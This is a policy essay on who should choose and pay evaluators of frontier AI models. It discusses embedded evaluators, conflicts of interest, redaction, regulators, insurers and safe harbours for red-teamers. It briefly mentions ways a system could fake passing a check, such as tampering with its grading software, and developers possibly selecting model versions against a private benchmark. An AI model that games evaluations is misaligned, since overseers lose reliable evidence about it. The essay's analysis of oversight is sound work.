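On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would be embedded at Anthropic. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Its staff are to attack new models to find weaknesses, test the models' safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

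Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the announcement called pooled or government funding preferable and said Anthropic was paying because neither yet existed. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, and its reason for paying is sound. But that reason doesn't explain why it chose Accenture, which already did a great deal of business with Anthropic.

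In an earlier announcement, Anthropic described a joint business group with Accenture focused on selling and installing Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Tens of thousands of Accenture programmers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Dario Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment to that point. The two companies also planned to invest together in a centre for designing new products, and to sell to banks, hospitals and governments.

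Accenture is large enough that the fee for the evaluation should matter little to it. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion reached Accenture as fees, the annual amount would be about 0.3% of its revenue of around $70 billion a year. The joint business is a bigger worry. A damaging report on Claude could hurt sales of a product that Accenture has trained its own staff to install, which would give Accenture a reason to be lenient even if it did the evaluation for free. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement (Reuters, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026), which suggests that investors value the connection.

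The agreement could pass AEF-1's clauses on control and disclosure, since Anthropic doesn't control Accenture and both companies have advertised their partnership. But it conflicts with the Forum's ban on other significant commercial business. It would also do badly under the accounting rules that defenders of developer-paid audits cite, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not regard an auditor as independent if it has a direct business relationship with the client. An auditor may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer, so Accenture's use of Claude Code might be acceptable, but a joint business group that sells the client's product would not be.

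The agreement does better on the Forum's other conditions, at least on paper. Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, and it has also admitted METR, so Accenture isn't the only outside evaluator. The terms of publication remain unsettled. Anthropic wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI told NPR much the same in November. AEF-1 had existed for nine months when Anthropic wrote this. It covers third-party evaluations in general, so the companies' claim about embedded evaluators was reasonable, but they could have started by adopting its terms.

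### OpenAI's first assessors and the gaps in AEF-1

The four organisations in OpenAI's first embedded assessments partly provide the variety of evaluators the Forum wants, though the safety researchers who spoke to NPR were disappointed with the programme.

One of the four, Goodfire, also has a tie to a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. Bak-Coleman uses this case to show that section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars control by the company under review but not by its rivals. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4 but could continue the work.

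A competitor's stake creates an unusual conflict, because Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, while OpenAI would prefer a favorable one. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out. But as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the investment doesn't show that Anthropic has any say in Goodfire's work. Heart specialists' associations in the United States have a stricter rule for such cases, which lets guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly keep people with such ties out of the final judgment.

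Goodfire is one example in a longer list of gaps. After Bak-Coleman first criticised the Forum's industry links in late November, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 in response. The second post, of 3 December, examines that response.

The checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so someone who resigned a month earlier can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that a METR employee had left OpenAI and then worked on a report evaluating it, but didn't appear in that report's checklist. A co-author of a Transluce study of GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the company's published account of the model.

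This criticism is stronger against the checklist than against the standard as a whole. Section 2.4 requires disclosure of any relevant potential conflict, and a recent job at the company under review surely counts as one. But most evaluators will answer only the questions on the form, and readers who see a completed checklist will assume it covered the obvious ties. Adding a question about the past four years would fix most of this problem with little extra work.

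Job offers are harder to deal with, since an evaluator may hope for a job that nobody has mentioned. A cooling-off period helps because it delays the reward. Four of the people credited with AEF-1, Conrad Stosz, George Balston, Charles Foster and Michael Chen, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which asked for such periods a month later. So people who worked on the standard knew about the remedy. They may have left it out because small organisations have to be able to meet a minimum standard.

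Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In the post's satirical example, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister, and the checklist has no question that would reveal this. Another objection is that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which matters most for evaluators that depend on donations.

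A checklist can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. AEF-1 can record whether a test had enough access, but it can't oblige the developer to grant access next time. Adan and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access behind them were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and most of these evaluators were far poorer than METR or Accenture, but an evaluator in California who needs a developer's permission to continue is in a similar position. The Forum's letter asks for evaluators' funding to be secure after an unflattering report, but it doesn't ask for them to have a right to return.

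### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a useful test because METR took no fee. Any remaining influence must come from something other than payment, and a paid auditor would face it too.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

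METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. AP (2026), reporting the result to the public, opened with the simpler summary that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

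METR easily meets both AEF-1 and the Forum's letter on control and payment. Conflicts of interest are less straightforward. One of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, and Bak-Coleman notes that METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, and METR told readers more than the question required, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page. But the talks damage independence in appearance, and disclosing them doesn't show whether they affected the work. METR could have kept that evaluator away from the conclusions, as the heart specialists would have done.

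Publication was the weakest point, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the Forum's letter allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

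Redaction mattered much less in an earlier METR exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because the speed of a company's research and the reasons for it are closer to its commercial secrets than most evidence about whether its models misbehave.

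METR's access also fell short of what the Forum asks for. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Few employees do either, so this may not breach the condition, but it limits how confidently METR could say that it had missed nothing.

It is hard to tell whether the main finding was independent of Anthropic's interests, because those interests conflicted. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors would like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast, and the figure also supported Amodei's argument that the industry needed to slow down, but it might alarm a regulator. So nobody can infer bias just from whether the number was high or low.

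A companion review gives better evidence of independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had little to gain from that second judgment, but METR published it. This shows that an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still contradict it in public, but not that an evaluator that also depends on the company for money would do so.

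### The White House deadline

Hired auditors will soon be more common. The six developers in the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to form internal safety teams. The Jerusalem Post reported a later deadline, 31 January 2027, for minimum standards on the companies' internal controls.

A company has to choose its auditor a month before it knows the minimum standards the auditor might apply. It could reasonably hire an auditor in December and begin the audit in February, but by then it will have agreed on the fee, the scope and perhaps the rules on publication.

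The accord's announced terms specify when a company must have an auditor, but not how independent the auditor must be. They don't specify whether the auditor may do other business with the company, how much it may see, who reads its report, or what happens after a bad one. Anthropic could presumably name Accenture as its auditor. The terms would also allow a developer that wanted a stricter arrangement to write AEF-1 and the Forum's ban on other significant business into its contract before the end of December.

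## The view that someone else must choose and pay the reviewer

A developer that writes AEF-1 into its auditor's contract in December 2026 can still hire a different auditor a year later. Critics of developer-paid review think this power matters more than any term in the contract. Reviewers want more work, so whoever can replace a reviewer can discipline it without threatening it or even complaining. Readers can learn about that power through disclosure, but the developer still holds it. The critics conclude that someone else must choose the reviewer and control its pay.

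The argument also requires that whoever chooses the reviewer in the developer's place has less at stake in the finding than the developer does. People who accept the rest of the argument often disagree about this.

None of this rules out using the industry's money. American drug companies pay fees that cover a large share of the cost of reviewing their medicines, but they owe the fee even if the regulator rejects the drug, and they can't take the application to a rival agency. A payment gives the payer leverage only if the payer can withhold it. (The drug industry does negotiate the fee programme with the agency every five years, which critics see as another route to influence.)

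### A pooled fund

One proposal would have developers fund assessments without choosing the assessors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At mid-2025 spending levels, that was about $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large listed American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, decide which assessors qualified, and choose and pay one for each job. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel.

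Under this plan, Larkfield could not have picked the ten-day test over the month-long one. The testing firm would also have had less to fear from a harsh report, since its next job would have depended on the fund.

Koivula and Tlaie expect companies to join voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its results could leave and withdraw its funding. A levy set by law would prevent that. They also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would give the industry a large say in how the fund works. Pooling the money reduces each company's influence over its reviewer, but the contributors still share some interests, such as avoiding a safety threshold that every leading model would fail.

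The sums may also be too small. Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation with Accenture, four times the largest contribution to the fund. A fund can also pay for 3,000 attempts on Larkfield's safeguards and still be unable to make Larkfield lift its usage cap.

### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each developer, set the fee and collect it from the developer. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment with payment from a central pool.

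*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine fields, including aviation, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Drawing on earlier research, it describes auditors chosen by the company they audit as lenient, because they want to be chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body also want to be chosen again, but they have to please that body, which gives them a reason to do good work. These are idealised types, and the paper does not measure which arrangement catches more faults.

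Stein and colleagues also note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, often because they also do consulting work. Accenture would still have had a conflict at Anthropic if a regulator had chosen it, because it would still have been selling and installing Claude. A regulator would have to exclude firms with such ties, which could leave very few to choose from in a field this small.

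Speed is another difficulty, because public tendering is inflexible. Larkfield's six weeks could pass before a regulator had compared the bids. Keeping several firms under contract in advance would help, though someone would have to pay them to be available.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board, rather than the issuer, choose which agency rated each new structured security, after agencies paid by issuers had given top grades to mortgage bonds that later collapsed. The final law only told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. That objection has some force for AI, where testing methods go out of date within months, but a regulator could address it by giving more assignments to firms whose earlier findings held up.

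### Government evaluators

A government can also employ the evaluators. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so a developer can't withhold a fee or replace them with a more lenient evaluator. But both have relied on voluntary agreements to see unreleased models, and a developer that can refuse access keeps some of the power it would have over an auditor it paid.

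A legal duty to submit models for testing would remove that power, though the launch date would still create pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so understaffing at the agency wouldn't delay a release. The institute still saw a case for government testing because, with only about five leading developers to cover, it could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which would have to be built first.

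Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because these expose sensitive information and take a lot of work to check. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security, and tests that use only the model's answers. Even then, a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. The estimate is rough, but hiring hundreds of people is hard when developers want the same candidates and pay far more than a civil service can.

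Governments also have an interest in what the tests find. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they trailed American models in performance and security. The Commerce Secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well be right, but the US government clearly wanted that result, and nobody can say whether CAISI would have chosen the same tests and emphasis if the government had wanted the opposite.

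A government that buys AI has reasons to go easy on its supplier, and sometimes reasons to be hard on it. Britain announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services on the same day it renamed its institute. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude, by contrast, an official who wanted to punish the company could have welcomed an alarming report.

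The usual remedy is to separate the evaluator from the department that promotes the industry. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated reactors. CAISI has no such separation, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs a programme to promote exports of American AI.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for business

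Some reformers would let developers choose their reviewers, but only from private bodies that the government licenses. These bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, would check whether developers meet safety outcomes set by the government. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued for a version that resembles bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

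Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the arrangement as separating three jobs that AI companies now combine: building a system, testing it, and setting the standard it must meet. Supporters argue that agencies understand the technology less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods. Under Fathom's model, developers would volunteer for verification to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom distinguishes verification from an audit of whether a company kept its promises. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, it compares verification to an independent crash test of the product.

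An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers by pointing to aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the maker doesn't have the final say. These arrangements are quite different. A listed company hires its own auditor. A drug company runs its own trials but submits them to a government agency it can't choose. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed. The comparison supports outside review in general, but it doesn't show that the company should pick the reviewer.

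The most detailed American version was the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised. It applied to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier, give it unredacted records, and receive a report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

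Verifiers would also have to disclose their sources of funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is clever because it gives verifiers a reason to document the problems they find.

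*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the bodies that certify them. A verifier with high standards could lose clients to a more lenient one. Competition could then lower the standard for passing the tests, although supporters count on it to improve them.

Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier risks its licence, so the developer is no longer the only one who can put it out of business. This works when failures are common and visible, but if a weak review leads to disaster once in fifty years, a lenient verifier can keep its clients and its licence for decades. The July text also defined protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves a great deal to judgment, and a regulator would struggle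 to prove that a verifier had judged wrongly. If only two or three bodies qualified, revoking one licence could leave a developer with almost nobody to hire.

A regulator could assign the licensed verifiers instead of letting developers pick. That would answer the objection and keep the specialist firms, but it would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Ball want. The July text required large developers to pay fees toward a federal register, so Congress could use similar fees to pay verifiers.

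States have gone ahead with milder versions. Connecticut's AI law, passed in spring 2026, lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. A developer that values this help has a reason to seek a certificate, but also to choose the verifier that grants one most easily.

### Insurers who risk their own capital

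AI Frontiers' essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Courts would hold developers responsible for harm, and an insurer would inspect each developer before setting its premium. An insurer could charge a careful developer less, or refuse to cover a launch until the developer fixed a fault.

This proposal still has the developer choose and pay the insurer, so it doesn't meet the demand that someone else do both. It challenges the assumption behind that demand, because an insurer profits from an accurate review, while most other funders profit from a particular answer. Unlike a lenient verifier, which keeps its fee if something goes wrong, a lenient insurer has to pay the claim. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion and the true chance of a full claim is 0.5% a year. Claims will cost the insurer an average of $5 million a year. If a careless inspector puts the chance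 at 0.1%, the insurer will budget for $1 million and lose an average of $4 million a year. If the inspector puts the chance too high, the insurer will lose the customer to a cheaper rival.

Insurers may also value safety that an individual developer would neglect. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fireproof house protects its neighbours, but its owner gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money when a fire doesn't spread, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers would gain from research that made all their models safer.

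This works only if developers would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing after an accident has little to insure. A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would go further by making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes, giving them a reason to monitor each other. They might then set up a jointly owned mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Such a mutual would bring the industry's interests back into the review, although each member would also have money at risk if another was careless. A company that insured itself through its own subsidiary would lack this check.

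Rare catastrophes are the greatest difficulty. In the example above, an insurer that mistook an annual risk of 0.5% for 0.1% would have a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim. Even ten years of records from five developers would probably not reveal the mistake. Assuming that claims are independent, there would be none 78% of the time if the true rate was 0.5%, and 95% of the time if it was 0.1%. The inspector would have to rely on engineering judgment, much as a verifier does. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are already adding AI exclusions to their policies. It proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. That would help with common accidents, but much less with disasters that haven't happened yet.

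An insurer's loss also stops at the policy limit. Under a policy with a $1 billion limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether the accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Gabriel Weil, who favours strong liability for AI developers, acknowledged in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that no plausible policy would cover the damages for a million deaths, and that nobody could sue after human extinction.

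Some proposals try to bring in more capital. Trout (2024) would make the government the insurer and require developers to buy cover at a price that reflects their risk. But the government would then set the prices while possibly also wanting its national industry to grow, and Trout accepts that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and can lose it if a defined disaster occurs. In exchange, developers would pay them a regular return. The return buyers demanded would serve as a rough public estimate of the danger, whereas an ordinary insurer might keep its estimate private. But bond buyers are unlikely to inspect models, so someone would still have to produce the information behind the price.

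Insurance and verification can therefore work together. CSIS also recommends licensing verifiers, and an insurer that hired one would want it to find faults before they led to claims. This would make the insurer a better client than the developer for harms within the policy limit.

### What European law requires

The European Union combines evaluators chosen by developers with a regulator that can run its own tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, as well as their own staff.

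The Code excuses a developer whose model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the required assessment. It also excuses a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but couldn't appoint one. That developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had argued for a similar rule that made outside assessment the default and allowed an exemption only after a failed four-week search. It expected the rule to give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market.

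A search of that length would take four of the six weeks before Larkfield's launch, so Larkfield would have to start it sooner. The exemption makes sense while experts are scarce, but it also gives a developer a reason to offer terms that no good expert will accept. A regulator could guard against this by asking what fee, access and time the developer had offered.

The Code leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer, so a lot depends on what counts as independent. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, expects evaluators to be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational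 influence". A strict reading could exclude anyone the developer pays, while a looser one would admit a firm with many other clients. The experts asked the AI Office to clarify the scoring and suggested criteria for financial independence, and the Office has said its views may change.

Article 92 allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the information it has requested is not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on draft rules for these evaluations, argued that the access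 evaluators receive affects how rigorous and trustworthy their work is.

These powers make the developer's choice of evaluator matter less, because an evaluator that passes a dangerous model knows that the AI Office may later test the same model with better access. But the threat is credible only if the office has enough staff to run such tests. The EU also has its own interests. Most leading developers are American, so European officials have less national pride invested in a favourable report, but a harsh report may look like help for European competitors.

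### Proposals in Congress

The strongest US proposal to put government evaluators inside AI companies is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

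Under the proposed legislation described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would no longer choose or pay the reviewer, and the reviewer's findings would have a way to affect deployment, which outside reviews have mostly lacked.

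Two other bills rely on private verifiers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law by early December. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits but did not specify who should choose or pay the auditors.

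Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would put it alongside the officials who promote American AI abroad. Government evaluators who spend every day at a company can also grow close to its staff, as private ones can. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to station examiners inside large banks. A 2009 review that the New York Fed commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors were often too deferential, even though the banks they examined could not hire or replace them. Moving evaluators regularly between companies would reduce this danger, but they would lose some of the knowledge they gain by staying.

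The SAFE AI Act would also start slowly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill passed early in 2027, its evaluators might not begin work until the second half of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. But a government with few evaluators needs time to recruit and train them.

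## The view that open evaluation makes the funder matter less

Readers of CAISI's results on DeepSeek, or of METR's report on Anthropic, have to decide how much to trust the organisation that did the work. Supporters of open evaluation want to make that decision less important. If testers publish everything needed to repeat a test, doubters can run it themselves, and so can the developer's rivals, which usually hope for the opposite result. If the developer and a rival get the same number, neither company's interest is likely to explain it.

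Repeating a test also repeats any flaws in its tasks, such as a coding test's failure to check for security. But if the tasks are public, critics can at least notice what is missing.

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal. In September 2026 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that compares AI systems on a fixed set of 68 unsolved problems, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a system must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program then checks the proof from scratch, so a system can't pass by tampering with its own software or by assuming the conclusion (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Anyone who has the proof can run the same check, and the result doesn't depend on who paid for the work.

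Failures are harder to check, because the tester may have given the system poor tools or too little time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and that four other models solved none. Someone would have to run those four models again under the same conditions to confirm those failures.

### What others need to repeat a test

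They need the tasks and the code that marks the answers, since a different marking rule can change a score even when the model hasn't changed. If a second AI model does the marking, evaluators should also publish that model's version and instructions, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED.

Readers also need to know the settings, including the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts. Epoch allowed each model one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In further runs with larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems (7%) instead of two (3%). A tester could have reported 7% to please OpenAI or 3% to embarrass it. Epoch kept 3% as the official score, listed the extra attempts separately, and published its code, so readers can see where both figures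 come from.

Transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, show whether it misunderstood a task, ran out of money or cheated. To repeat the test, outsiders also need the same model. Developers often update or withdraw models, and Epoch tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra that outsiders may never be able to run.

Testers also have to report the problems that models fail to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solutions that AI companies announce as "a numerator without a denominator", because the companies seldom disclose how many problems their models tried. Epoch fixed its list of problems in advance and reported results for all of them. Even then, small differences in scores may mean little. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

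### A safe harbour for testers

A developer can still stop people from repeating a test by closing their accounts. Larkfield's testing firm made only 300 of its 3,000 planned attempts to get past the model's safeguards. After the launch, any customer could make the other 2,700, but terms of use commonly forbid such attempts.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. The bans were meant for people with bad intentions, but they also covered researchers. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it copied existing work. Researchers also feared lawsuits under American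 laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing digital locks. Some may have chosen milder topics as a result, which would let a company influence research without paying for it.

The paper asked developers for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or taking their data. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, so that the company would not choose who tests its systems.

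One worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Protection would depend on what testers did, and anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. But someone has to judge good faith, and the paper argues that the company should not do so alone. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment for themselves, and their safe harbours covered only conventional security research. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, although the paper still describes the scope of that safe harbour as unclear.

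Later that year, speakers at a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, were still asking for these protections. Developers have since put more effort into bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected testers to look for ways around its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI ran a contest on biological misuse and required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Bounties can uncover serious faults, but a company that chooses the testers and can keep their findings secret has the same editorial control over their work as over a hired auditor's.

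### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch's original FrontierMath benchmark, announced in November 2024, consisted of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch kept them private so that developers couldn't train models on them. Leading models solved less than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25%. On the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a revised version of its paper.

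OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure.

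Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still finalising as a holdout set. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked before the November launch, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent, so a rival of OpenAI had no way to repeat the test.

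OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Even if it kept that promise, it could have scored many versions of a model on FrontierMath during development and continued with whichever did best. Several commenters on the LessWrong post raised this possibility. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

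In April 2025 Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and measured about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's own score is weak evidence that OpenAI had exploited its access, because the two tests differed in several ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the other 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model and used less computing. The gap does show that a score means little unless the model and settings are fixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report.

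The held-out problems give better evidence. The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own the 50 holdout problems and see their wording (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). A company with that much money could hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch withheld more when it added a harder set, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions for the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. But eight solved problems is a small sample, and the result doesn't show whether access affected o3's score.

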